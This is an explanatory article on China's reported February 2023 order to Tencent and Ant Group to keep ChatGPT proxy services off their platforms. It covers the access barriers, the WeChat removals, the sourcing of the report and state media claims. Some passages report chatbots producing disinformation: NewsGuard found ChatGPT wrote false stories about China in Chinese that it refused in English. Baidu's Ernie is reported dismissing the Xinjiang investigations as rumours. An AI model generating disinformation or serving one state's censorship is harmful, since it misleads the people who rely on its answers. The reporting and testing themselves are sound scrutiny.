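# China's February 2023 order to Tencent and Ant Group to cut off access to ChatGPT

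## How people in China reached ChatGPT before February 2023

On 22 February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, directly or through third parties. Nikkei's unnamed sources also said that technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own, according to The Business Post's same-day summary, *Don’t offer ChatGPT services* (2023). The instruction is an early case of a government restricting a general-purpose chatbot, and it came less than five months before China issued national rules for such services.

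ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions and writes text and computer code, in Chinese as well as English. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released it on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users six days later. Tencent runs WeChat, China's biggest messaging app, which people also use to pay bills and read the news. Ant Group, the financial technology affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. Both apps host mini programs, which are small apps that run inside them and that the host company can suspend. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the state's main regulator of online content, and the Great Firewall is the state's system of laws and filters that blocks foreign websites.

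### Two barriers

OpenAI itself did not accept sign-ups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia or parts of Africa (Ye, *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, Reuters, 13 February 2023). To register, people in China needed a foreign phone number and a foreign IP address, the number that shows where a connection comes from. They usually got the IP address through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country (Deng, *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform*, South China Morning Post). OpenAI told Reuters that conditions in certain countries made it "difficult or impossible" to offer its technology there in a way consistent with its mission, but it did not specify the countries or the conditions.

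Much of the obstacle to using ChatGPT was OpenAI's doing, as Hong Kong shows. The Great Firewall does not cover the city, but Gordon, who wrote *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* (2023) there for *Fortune* in January, had still not been able to try the chatbot.

The second barrier is the firewall. When someone opens a website, the browser looks up the site's address, then sends the site's name unencrypted while setting up an encrypted connection. The firewall can falsify the result of the lookup or break the connection when the name is sent. Encryption hides everything after that, so the firewall can block a chatbot's whole site but not individual questions. It is mostly hidden from the public who decides which sites to block. Jeremy Daum, a China law scholar at Yale, told the technology magazine Rest of World (Chiu, 2024) that when many sites are blocked at once,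 the decision usually comes from CAC officials.

China had probably not blocked ChatGPT before the February instruction. Ye wrote on 13 February that Chinese authorities were not blocking either OpenAI or ChatGPT. Chiu reported that data from GFWeb, a research platform that tests millions of websites from inside and outside China, date the block on ChatGPT's domain to 2 March 2023, eight days after Nikkei Asia's story. In March the authorities also blocked dozens of alternative chatbots and sites built on OpenAI's technology.

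Some accounts from the time seem to disagree. *Tencent's WeChat Restricts ChatGPT Mini Programs* (2022), from Pandaily, a news site on Chinese technology, called the chatbot "inaccessible" in mainland China that December, and later reports said people needed a VPN to get past the firewall. But a block by OpenAI is easy to confuse with a block by the firewall, because either one leaves the user without ChatGPT. The measurements could also have missed a temporary slowdown, since they tested for blocked domains. Still, on the better evidence, people in mainland China needed a VPN that winter mainly to get past OpenAI's own block.

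OpenAI was less strict about access to its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a news item on the company's July 2024 API cut-off, notes that until then OpenAI appears to have answered requests from countries it did not officially support. Ye likewise found the models behind ChatGPT "relatively accessible" in China in early 2023, and Chinese firms were building them into social networks and shopping apps.

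### The route of a question through WeChat

For people without a VPN and a foreign phone number, the practical way to reach ChatGPT was through a proxy service. These services were apps or accounts that passed users' questions to a foreign chatbot and returned the answers, often for a fee. In January 2023, for example, a student in Wuhan could have opened a mini program of this kind in WeChat and typed in a question about an essay.

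A user's question goes from the phone first to a server run by the mini program's operator. Tencent provides the window where the user types and the search box used to find the program, and it can withdraw both. If Tencent suspends the program, the user sees a notice instead of the chat.

The operator's server can count the question against a paid allowance and check it against a list of forbidden words. Some operators screened questions this way. When Reuters asked ChatGPT for its thoughts on President Xi Jinping, the chatbot replied that it had no personal opinions and gave a range of views. When asked the same question, a proxy on WeChat replied that the conversation violated the rules.

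If the question passes, the server sends it to OpenAI's API with the operator's key, a password that identifies the paying customer. The request leaves China at this point, and the firewall can stop it if the API's address is on the blocklist. GreatFire's *在中国大陆能打开 openai.com/index/dall-e-2/ 吗?* (2026), a page of results from a group that monitors the firewall, now lists both the API and the chatbot's original address as blocked, though 16 of the 29 OpenAI hosts the group tested remain reachable. An operator can get around even a complete block by placing the server abroad, so that only traffic to that server crosses the firewall.

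The request finally reaches OpenAI, which can refuse it or close the account behind it. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, warns that offering access from an unsupported country may have that result. But the API key belongs to the mini program's operator, so all the program's users appear to OpenAI as a single customer. If the operator registered with foreign details, little in the request points to China. If OpenAI accepts the request, its model writes an answer, which the operator's server sends to the user's phone.

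Fact-checkers in Taiwan tried a service on the messaging app LINE that seems to have worked the same way. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「ChatGPT VIP試用服務,月付199打賞訂閱」?* (2023), the chat group answered 15 questions in a day and then asked for payment. The circulating message gave the price as 199 Taiwan dollars. The centre consulted a computer scientist, who judged that the service was relaying questions to OpenAI's servers and posting the replies.

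A Chinese regulator can block access more effectively at some of these four points than at others. OpenAI is a foreign company outside the CAC's reach. The firewall can block an address, but operators can move to a new one. The CAC can reach operators in China, but many were hobbyists, and a new one could start up as soon as an old one closed. Tencent is a single company in Shenzhen that hosts every mini program on WeChat and can remove any of them without using a network filter. An order to Tencent therefore covers thousands of potential operators at once, including those whose servers are abroad. It doesn't affect people who have their own VPN and account, but they are a much smaller group.

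### What the "ChatGPT" services ran on

Almost none of these services can have been ChatGPT in the strict sense, because OpenAI first offered the chatbot's own model through its API on 1 March 2023, a week after the February instruction became public. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes that model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) noted that ChatGPT had until then been available only through OpenAI's web page.

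An operator in December or January had other options, the simplest of which was to use an older OpenAI model. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT descends from, since 2020, and many brands had been calling the later GPT-3.5 version "the ChatGPT API", according to *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT and Whisper Speech-to-Text APIs*. When Proximai, a company in Shenzhen, added a talking character to its social app in December 2022, Ye described it as using ChatGPT's "underlying tech", which is consistent with the use of one of these older models.

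Hobbyists also built tools that could reach the real ChatGPT through WeChat, without OpenAI's support. Pandaily described open-source projects that linked an ordinary WeChat account to a registered OpenAI account, so that the chatbot's replies appeared in a group chat like messages from any other member.

An operator could also use ChatGPT's name without providing access to it. Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* described dozens of mini programs that "claim to offer services from ChatGPT", and users had no easy way to test the claim. It is unknown how many provided no access.

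Potential profit may partly explain why operators kept trying. One WeChat account that Reuters found charged 9.99 yuan ($1.47) for 20 questions, or about seven US cents each. In March, OpenAI priced its new model at $0.002 per thousand tokens (word fragments that add up to roughly 750 English words), which it said was a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. A proxy running on GPT-3.5 in February therefore paid OpenAI about two cents for a 750-word exchange, while a service that didn't use an OpenAI model paid it nothing.

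### The December 2022 removals

Tencent first acted against these services about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Interest was already high. Dao Insights' *Tencent restricts ChatGPT mini programs on Wechat* (2022) reported that a ChatGPT hashtag on the social network Weibo had drawn more than 14 million views by 16 December. Gizmochina's *WeChat hinders progress of AI with ChatGPT restriction* (2022) reported the restrictions on 15 December. Deng found that by Friday the 16th, a search for "ChatGPT" in WeChat returned no mini programs.

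People who opened one program found a notice that it had suspended service. Deng translated the reason as content that "did not fall within the scope" of the platform's open service; Gizmochina's version was that the content belonged to the platform's "unopened service scope". In both versions, the stated reason was that WeChat had not opened this kind of service to mini programs. The reported wording does not refer to a law, a regulator or an offending answer, and Tencent gave Deng no further comment.

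The removals were narrow. The developers' official WeChat accounts, which they use to post to followers, stayed online, as did tutorials on how to get to ChatGPT, although Pandaily added that WeChat had shut some accounts over suspicious activity. The removals also didn't last. By mid-February, Ye counted dozens of WeChat bots that ran on OpenAI's technology, some as mini programs and some as automated accounts.

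Tencent had its own reasons to act, because Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what appears on them. Under Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law, as it stood in 2022, a network operator that discovered prohibited information from its users had to stop transmitting it at once, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Operators that failed to do so could be fined and, in serious cases, have their business suspended. Since August 2022, CAC provisions have also required mini program platforms, as app distributors, to vet and supervise the apps they carry. In practice, companies do much of the censoring themselves. *当人工智能遇上中国政权的信息控制，足以扭曲国际信息流通* (Cook 2023), by Sarah Cook of the American advocacy group Freedom House, describes detailed government and Communist Party rules alongside each company's own blacklist and enforcement methods.

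None of these duties was written with chatbots in mind, but lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun noted in Duan, Cai and colleagues (2023), *从 ChatGPT看生成式 AI的合规挑战与应对*, that existing law already governs how companies develop and use generative AI. Proxy services are hard for a platform to handle under these rules because a foreign model writes each answer on the spot. Tencent cannot review the answers beforehand, and whether anyone screens them depends on an operator Tencent may know little about.

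Tencent reportedly blocked access to ChatGPT on WeChat on 12 December 2022, following a directive from the authorities. *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'... Concerns Over Criticism Like "Lifelong Rule*, by Lee in a South Korean newspaper, attributes this to an unnamed source in the Chinese technology industry, summarising a 23 February report in the Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Nikkei's Japanese daily. If this is true, regulators stepped in within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the February instruction repeated or widened an earlier one.

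The evidence for this is thin. It rests on one anonymous source and comes from an English translation of a Korean summary of a Japanese article. The date is also doubtful, since Japanese and Korean both write December as "month 12" and a translator could easily have mistaken the month for a day. The 12th is possible, because it was the Monday of the week in which Deng places the ban. Tech Wire Asia also attributed Tencent's suspensions to regulatory pressure, but its article draws on Nikkei's reporting, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The December reports don't mention an order, and Gizmochina called the reason unclear. An order is still plausible, but a company with Tencent's legal exposure might well have removed the programs unprompted, so the removals are weak evidence of one.

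## What regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group

Nikkei Asia's story of 22 February 2023 described an order, unlike the December reports. Other outlets repeated it mostly in Nikkei's own words. The Business Post, a Bangladeshi newspaper, carried much of the text that evening, and ANI, an Indian news agency, sent out a close copy on 24 February. The claim therefore appeared in several newspapers that week but still came from one set of sources.

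### Nikkei's claims and their sources

Nikkei's main claim was that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their apps, "either directly or via third parties". It attributed this to "people with direct knowledge of the matter", a phrase newspapers normally reserve for people who received an instruction, saw it or were present when it was given. Nikkei Asia did not say where these people worked. Its Japanese sister paper, the Nihon Keizai Shimbun, ran the same story the next day and described its sources as people in the Chinese IT industry, according to Lee. If the two papers used the same sources, the information came from the companies' side rather than from officials.

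The ban on offering ChatGPT "directly" would have stopped Tencent from building the chatbot into WeChat, but there is no sign that Tencent or Ant planned to do anything like that. Nikkei noted that Chinese companies announcing chatbots that month all stressed that their products did not integrate ChatGPT. The ChatGPT services on WeChat were proxies run by other people, so the ban on offering it "via third parties" had nearly all the practical effect.

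The same people told Nikkei that technology companies, not only Tencent and Ant, would also have to report to regulators before launching their own ChatGPT-like services. Nikkei did not explain whether companies would only have to notify regulators or would have to wait for approval. Waiting for approval would have been a much heavier burden for a company like Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was due in March.

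Nikkei's third claim was that Tencent, under regulatory pressure, had already suspended several third-party services, whether they connected to ChatGPT or were copycats. Nikkei cited "people familiar with the matter", a looser phrase that can include people who heard the news second-hand. But this claim was the easiest to check, because anyone with WeChat could look for the services. Tencent had reason to suspend both kinds, since a forbidden answer from a copycat would have caused it the same trouble.

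Nikkei gave the motive as "growing alarm in Beijing" over the chatbot's uncensored replies, without attributing this to anyone. The Nihon Keizai Shimbun reasoned that ChatGPT draws mainly on Western data, which contains many critical views of China, and inferred that the authorities probably acted because a chatbot could repeat such criticism of the leadership. That is plausible, but neither paper quoted anyone who knew of the order giving that reason. OpenAI, Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group did not immediately respond to Nikkei's request for comment.

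### Two executives' explanations

Nikkei also quoted unnamed executives at two leading Chinese technology companies. It did not name the companies either, so it is unclear whether they included Tencent or Ant.

One said that the company had understood from the start that ChatGPT "can never enter China due to issues with censorship", and that China would need its own versions. The other said that some users will inevitably ask politically sensitive questions, and that the platform would be "held accountable for the results" even though it cannot control the chatbot's responses. Regulators had already targeted his company during their crackdown on the technology industry, and it would not have added ChatGPT even without a ban.

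That week, Time magazine published a ChatGPT answer that a Chinese platform could not safely show its users. Asked whether Xi Jinping was legitimate, ChatGPT mentioned stability and economic growth, but also "human rights issues and political repression".

These statements explain why a platform would keep ChatGPT out, but they are weak evidence that regulators told Tencent to do so. The second executive treated the ban as a fact, but he may have learned of it from Nikkei's reporter. As in December, a company that feared liability could also have acted without an order. An order would have made more difference to the proxy services, whose operators had less to lose than Tencent did. The first executive's view also suited the industry, since Chinese companies developing their own chatbots stood to gain if ChatGPT stayed out.

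### Checks on WeChat

The South China Morning Post looked at what had happened to the services themselves. On 22 February, Feng, in *ChatGPT ban*, checked four WeChat accounts that had let people use ChatGPT without a VPN or a foreign phone number. All four had stopped offering it:

- Yibai Technology had removed the button that activated ChatGPT.
- ChatGPTRobot's account carried a notice that its mini program was under suspension for breaking "relevant laws and regulations".
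- Shenlan BL and AI Duihua had each told users over the weekend that the service was "unavailable", without a specific reason, and had asked them to move to new accounts.

The new accounts were still working on Wednesday afternoon, so Tencent was closing individual accounts and had not yet cut off the connection they used. CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) was more definite, describing access as apparently closed, but it did not mention the replacement accounts.

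CNN found that the operators' explanations differed. AIGC Chat Robot, like ChatGPTRobot, cited a violation of laws and regulations, but neither said which laws. ChatgptAiAi and Chat AI Conversation attributed their closures to "relevant business changes" and policy changes, and Shenlan BL cited "various reasons". CNN concluded that the cause of the closures was unclear. Some operators may have shut down on their own when they saw others disappear.

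The references to the law were new. The December notice that Deng reported had said only that the content fell outside the scope of WeChat's service. The change could mean that officials had become involved, but Chinese platforms use the stock phrase "relevant laws and regulations" for many kinds of removal.

Feng also reported that regulators had asked one operator, whose proxy was still running, not to speak to the media. This is better evidence of official involvement than any of the notices because it did not come from Nikkei's sources. It suggests that regulators were not leaving everything to Tencent. But the operator was anonymous, and the request doesn't show that Tencent received an order.

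Nikkei's claim about Tencent is probably right, because people with direct knowledge described an order, services closed at about the same time, and at least one operator had heard from regulators. The claim about Ant Group has much less support. Feng and CNN both checked services on WeChat, but neither reported a closure on Alipay, so the claim rests only on Nikkei's unnamed sources.

### The week of the report

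Chen reported in *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance* that the science and technology minister, Wang Zhigang, took a question about ChatGPT at a government press conference on Friday 24 February.

| Date in February 2023 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 18–19 (weekend) | Shenlan BL and AI Duihua tell users that ChatGPT is unavailable | Feng |
| 20 (Monday) | State media release a video critical of ChatGPT | CNN |
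| By 22 (Wednesday) | ChatGPTRobot and AIGC Chat Robot announce suspensions | CNN |
| 22 (Wednesday) | Nikkei Asia reports the February instruction | The Business Post |
| 23 (Thursday) | Shares in three Chinese AI companies fall | CNN |
| 24 (Friday) | The science minister answers a question about ChatGPT | Chen |

The weekend closures came before both the video and Nikkei's story, so neither can have caused them. If the closures followed from the instruction, regulators had given it by 19 February, before the public learned of it on 22 February.

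The blocking may have begun even earlier. NDTV's *Chinese Apps Remove ChatGPT As Country Scrambles To Launch Own Version* (2023) cited a user who told the South China Morning Post that WeChat had blocked his personal account the week before, three days after he connected it to ChatGPT through an API. Sarah Cook wrote in Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023) that links to ChatGPT workarounds had reportedly stopped appearing in searches on WeChat and on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, around 10 February. Her article also ran in The Diplomat on 21 February, so it cannot have drawn on Nikkei's story.

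Tencent might have hidden the links on WeChat for its own reasons, but Taobao belongs to a rival group, which is less likely to have independently done the same at about the same time. A shared instruction would explain both, although the companies could also have been reacting to the sudden publicity. Cook did not say who first reported the disappearance, and Reuters still found dozens of ChatGPT bots on WeChat on 13 February. Regulators may have given several instructions over some weeks, and Nikkei's sources may have described only the latest.

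On Thursday, investors sold shares in companies that had no reported part in the proxy services. Beijing Haitian Ruisheng, which produces data for AI, closed down 8.4%. Hanwang Technology and Beijing Deep Glint, which develop AI products, closed down 10% and 5.5%. CNN linked the falls to news that WeChat apps had removed ChatGPT. Investors perhaps feared that restrictions on an American chatbot would spread to Chinese AI. They were probably already nervous, since Time linked an earlier drop in technology shares to a newspaper's warning about AI investments. The falls are evidence of how investors read the news and do not independently support Nikkei's account of the order.

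### Silence from the government and the companies

Wang neither confirmed nor denied the instruction at Friday's press conference. He said ChatGPT was "very hot indeed" and that China had adopted "some corresponding measures in regard to ethics" for new technologies, including AI, but did not say what they were. According to Time, another official from his ministry told a news conference that day that technology like ChatGPT could be useful in many industries.

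A month later, Tencent's management answered a question on an earnings call about the opportunities and challenges of ChatGPT. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that management talked about giving the company's own AI model a solid foundation instead of rushing. Neither Tencent, Ant nor any regulator seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the instruction since.

Nikkei did not say which regulators gave the instruction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most likely candidate because it oversees online content, but Ant, as a payments company, also answers to financial regulators. Nobody has reported whether the instruction was in writing, when regulators gave it or whether it had an end date. It is also unclear how many companies received it. Nikkei referred to "major Chinese tech companies" in its opening sentence but named only Tencent and Ant.

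### How regulators give unpublished instructions

Such gaps are common because Chinese regulators often direct companies privately. Officials may phone a company, send it a message or call its managers to a meeting. The company then acts in its own name, and affected users see a general reference to the law or the platform's rules. Cook notes that much of what outsiders know about how censorship works day to day comes from leaked directives, former employees and current staff who speak anonymously.

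Officials can also influence companies through state shareholdings. According to Freedom House, a government entity bought stakes in two Alibaba subsidiaries in early January 2023, and one new board member had the same name as a CAC official. These "golden shares" are usually about 1% of a company but tend to come with a board seat and a veto over key decisions, such as who oversees content moderation. The government was reportedly discussing a similar purchase from Tencent. There is no evidence that regulators used such stakes for the February instruction.

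Sometimes the recipient of an order publishes it. In early February 2023, Apple removed the social media app Damus from its Chinese app store at the CAC's demand, two days after the app became available there. Damus posted a copy of the notice on Twitter, which made the regulator and its demand public. Operators on WeChat had nothing comparable to publish if they received only Tencent's standard notice.

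In a later case, the Financial Times reported in September 2025, citing three people, that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) relayed that report. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) then cited people who asked to remain anonymous "because the decision isn't public". Although two newsrooms reported the order, its details were uncertain. The Financial Times withdrew a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips, and Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, describes the ban as reported and its legal instrument as unclear.

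The Nvidia order is better established than the February instruction, because reporters named the regulator and the product, and sources confirmed it to a second news organisation. No newsroom outside the Nikkei group appears to have reported the February instruction from its own sources. Time referred that week to "explicit bans" on WeChat hosting ChatGPT proxies, but it did not say how it knew.

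### Mistakes in later accounts

Later writers often got the instruction wrong, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP* makes several of the usual mistakes. It says regulators told "Alibaba and Tencent" on 22 February that they could not offer ChatGPT, and that Tencent suspended services immediately after this "announcement". Nikkei named Ant Group rather than Alibaba, and described Ant as Alibaba's financial technology affiliate. There was no announcement, and the closures had begun before the 22nd.

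China did not stop its own companies from developing chatbots, although Tech Wire Asia wrote that the authorities had acted to stop Chinese technology giants "from pursuing the technology". The same article correctly summarised the reporting requirement. Baidu's behaviour does not fit a ban on development. On the day Nikkei's story appeared, its chief executive, Robin Li, discussed Ernie Bot on an earnings call, and the company said it would use the chatbot in its search engine, voice assistant and self-driving technology.

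Nikkei reported an instruction to Tencent and Ant Group about their platforms. It did not report a new law or a ban on individual use, and ChatGPT did not become illegal in China on 22 February. The Great Firewall blocked the chatbot only in March, and no available source connects the block to the instruction.

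## What state media said, and what happened to a Chinese chatbot

On 20 February 2023, two days before Nikkei Asia reported the instruction, China's biggest English-language newspaper, the state-controlled China Daily, accused ChatGPT of helping to spread American propaganda. The accusation suggests one possible motive for the instruction, and the suspension earlier that month of ChatYuan, a Chinese chatbot, suggests another.

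### China Daily's case against ChatGPT

The accusation came from Media Unlocked, a short video programme that the China Daily reporters Meng Zhe and Xu-Pan Yiru have hosted since 2019. Meng, Xu-Pan and Ge (2024) describe it in *How CNN smears Chinese journalists by labeling them as AI fiction (I)* as explaining facts about China, often to counter "biased Western narratives". Meng warned that ChatGPT could "provide a helping hand to the US government in its spread of disinformation", according to The Verge's *China regulators rein in AI chatbots over fears of uncensored replies*. The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation* quotes the same words from a China Daily post on Weibo, so the newspaper was addressing Chinese readers as well as foreigners on Twitter and YouTube, which the Great Firewall blocks.

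In a longer video, Xu-Pan asked ChatGPT about Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The chatbot cited "reports of human rights abuses against Uighur Muslims", including mass internment and forced labour. Xu-Pan called this "perfectly in line with US talking points". In its tweet, which the technology site Mezha reproduced, China Daily also cited an unnamed expert who said a few articles were enough to influence ChatGPT's output on a specific question.

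Other state media were friendlier that month. On 14 February a Chinese newspaper carried *跟ChatGPT唠嗑，有风险？* ("Is chatting with ChatGPT risky?", 2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Huang Tiejun, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Xinhua that ChatGPT was epoch-making. The report also listed risks, including factual errors, biased data and information warfare. Its example of information warfare came from researchers at McGill University in Canada, not from the US government. They had given an older OpenAI model about 5,000 broadcast news articles on COVID-19 and had it write "counterfactual news" about the pandemic. An executive at a Chinese AI company called for rules on AI-generated content and tools to detect it, not for a ban.

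Five days before the critical video, China Daily had been positive about ChatGPT. The page for its *Will ChatGPT replace humans?* (2023) said some experts ranked the technology among the greatest inventions since the internet and smartphones. The state-run Securities Times published a warning on 9 February, but it was about overheated ChatGPT-related shares, according to Asia Business Daily's *Between Technological Competition and Information Censorship... AI Chatbot Dilemma Facing China*.

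### Western sources, propaganda and steering

China Daily treated three separate claims as one: that ChatGPT's answers reflect mostly Western sources, that this makes them US propaganda, and that the US government could steer them. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

There is good evidence that a language model's sources matter. It learns which words tend to follow others in its training text, so views common there tend to appear in its answers. The University of Copenhagen's *ChatGPT promotes American norms and values* (2023) reports research in which ChatGPT reflected American values even when asked about other countries. Freedom House cites a 2021 study by Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang that compared two language algorithms, one trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia and the other on Baidu's online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia version treated "democracy" as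 a positive term, while the Baidu version linked it to words like "chaos".

Four days after China Daily's post, a fact-checking team tested ChatGPT on Xinjiang and other subjects. In Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?*, two staff members each asked the chatbot 14 questions in English, in simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and in traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 84 answers. When asked whether re-education camps for Uyghurs exist, ChatGPT answered yes both times in English, but three of its four replies in Chinese hedged, with phrases such as "there are different views". Two runs per script are too few to rule out chance, but one would expect this pattern if the answers follow the sources available in each language.

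*ChatGPT的涉华话语构建*, a Chinese academic paper on how ChatGPT talks about China, gives the fullest defence of the propaganda claim. The researchers prompted the chatbot with keywords related to "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and analysed its replies. They found negative themes such as authoritarianism and conflict, and concluded that ChatGPT had become an agent of US and Western ideology. ChatGPT also gave arguments on both sides before summing up, which in their view hides its position. But if even a balanced answer counts as disguised ideology, it is hard to see what answer would not. A slant picked up from training text is also different from a message directed by a government.

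The Xinjiang answer is also a poor example of US propaganda, because the US government is far from the only source of the allegations. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. *We don’t want to see an Orwellian mix of fact and fiction* (Tang, 2023), an Associated Press report, describes Uyghurs facing forced labour and arbitrary detention. Beijing denies abuses and calls the camps vocational schools for combating extremism and terrorism.

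ChatGPT also repeated that denial. Its English replies to Radio Free Asia mentioned it, and every Chinese reply included the official description of the camps. The testers also reported "surprisingly balanced and even frank" answers in simplified Chinese, although the US government funds Radio Free Asia, which might be expected to emphasize Chinese influence on the chatbot.

China Daily's claim about steering rests on its expert's remark about a few articles. The remark is plausible for an obscure subject on which little else exists, but so much has been written about Xinjiang that a handful of planted articles would be a tiny share of the training text about it. If a few articles were enough, Beijing could plant them too. Xinhua had also told its readers that ChatGPT could not search the web, so anyone planting articles would have had to do so before OpenAI collected its training data. Pressing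 OpenAI to change the model would be more direct, but China Daily's published claims include no evidence that US officials had done that or planted articles.

People working for Chinese officials have apparently used ChatGPT to write propaganda. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI says it banned accounts, probably from China, whose operators used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign against American data centres. The operators posed as Americans and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial-level government clients. But OpenAI chooses what it investigates and publishes, so its reports are weak evidence about what the US government does.

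### When ChatGPT repeated Beijing's claims

Seven weeks after warning that ChatGPT could spread disinformation, China Daily used the chatbot to support a false claim. *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative* (Wang, 2023), published by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes the case. In a video of 12 April, China Daily alleged that the United States ran a secret biological laboratory in Almaty, Kazakhstan. As confirmation, the video showed that ChatGPT, when asked in Chinese who had set up the laboratory with Kazakhstan, answered that the US Department of Defense funded it.

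That answer was out of date, and it would not have supported the claim even if true. Kazakhstan and the United States created the laboratory under an agreement on dismantling weapons infrastructure, and the US once helped pay for it. By 2020, according to Kazakhstan's foreign ministry, Kazakhstan fully owned and funded the laboratory and employed only its own citizens there. Wang believed this was the first time Chinese state media had cited a chatbot as an authority on a topic in the news.

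Two weeks later NewsGuard published a test of ChatGPT in English and Chinese. In *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English*, Wang (2023) gave the chatbot seven prompts, each asking for a news article that advanced a false story about China, such as that Washington had staged the 2019 Hong Kong protests or that China had never detained Uyghurs in Xinjiang. ChatGPT refused six of the seven in English, even after repeated attempts, but wrote all seven in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

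Seven prompts are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a difference between one in seven and seven in seven is unlikely to be chance. NewsGuard asked for false articles, so its test measured how often the chatbot refused. The gap may reflect OpenAI training the chatbot to refuse more reliably in English, rather than what ChatGPT had learned about China. Radio Free Asia asked ordinary questions and got more mixed results. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea of ChatGPT as an American propaganda tool, since Chinese readers could easily get Beijing's version from it.

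OpenAI has long since replaced the model that NewsGuard tested. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a more recent example from May 2025, in which a user reported that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot refused to explain how to make Xi Jinping step down but answered the same question about Donald Trump. This is one person's experience, not a test. It fits an older problem at Microsoft, which runs a censored version of its Bing search engine in China. According to Freedom House, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found in December 2021 that Bing was also censoring Chinese-language search suggestions for users in North America.

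Chinese chatbots follow Beijing's line much more closely. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders describes asking three of them sensitive questions. Baidu's Ernie dismissed investigations of the Xinjiang camps as "rumours" from forces hostile to China.

### ChatYuan

Yuanyu Intelligence, a start-up in Hangzhou, launched a chatbot called ChatYuan on 3 February 2023. It ran as a mini program inside WeChat, and many described it as China's first answer to ChatGPT. The company said the chatbot could answer questions on subjects from law to health and help with writing, Taiwan News reported.

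Users soon shared screenshots of ChatYuan's answers. When asked about the economy, it listed weak growth, too little investment, pollution and a severe property bubble, and concluded that the outlook was "not optimistic". It also called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression, a description that Beijing rejects.

ChatYuan's founder told reporters that it would "filter certain keywords" and had more layers of review than might be usual abroad. When China Digital Times, a US-based site that tracks Chinese censorship, asked the chatbot for its opinion of Xi Jinping, it replied that the entry contained rule-breaking terms, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?*. The Business Standard cites a similar finding by the Wall Street Journal. But the filter was inconsistent. Another screenshot shows ChatYuan praising Xi as "a great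 leader, a reformist".

A question about the economy can pass this kind of filter because it may contain no forbidden words, but the answer can still be objectionable. To catch such answers, the company would have had to judge the meaning of each reply before sending it, which is much harder than matching words against a list.

The service closed within a week. Taiwan News and Asia Business Daily say it was suspended three days after launch, while Global Voices says six. Six days is better supported because Global Voices dates the suspension notice to 9 February. That notice cited a violation of regulations, but a later one gave "system maintenance" as the reason and said the chatbot would be back soon.

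The company would not discuss the suspension with Taiwan News. Its lead developer insisted to the Washington Post that technical errors were the cause, according to Al Jazeera's *China wants AI to rival ChatGPT. Censorship makes that tricky*. That is possible, since in March Stars and Stripes (2023) carried a Washington Post report that several small Chinese chatbots had gone offline almost at once, either because of censorship or because too many people tried to use them.

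But the developer, Xu Liang, also told the Washington Post that Ernie Bot, even if Baidu launched it on time, was "highly likely to be suspended soon". He would have had little reason to expect this of Baidu, a much larger company with far more engineers, if ChatYuan's problems were only technical. ChatYuan was more likely suspended for breaching content rules, though it is not clear whether a regulator, Tencent or the company behind ChatYuan made the decision.

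Xu was wrong about Baidu, which opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) published a test in which the chatbot gave state-approved answers to taboo questions or refused to process them. Baidu had apparently kept its chatbot online by censoring it more thoroughly than Yuanyu had censored its own.

### Why regulators might have acted

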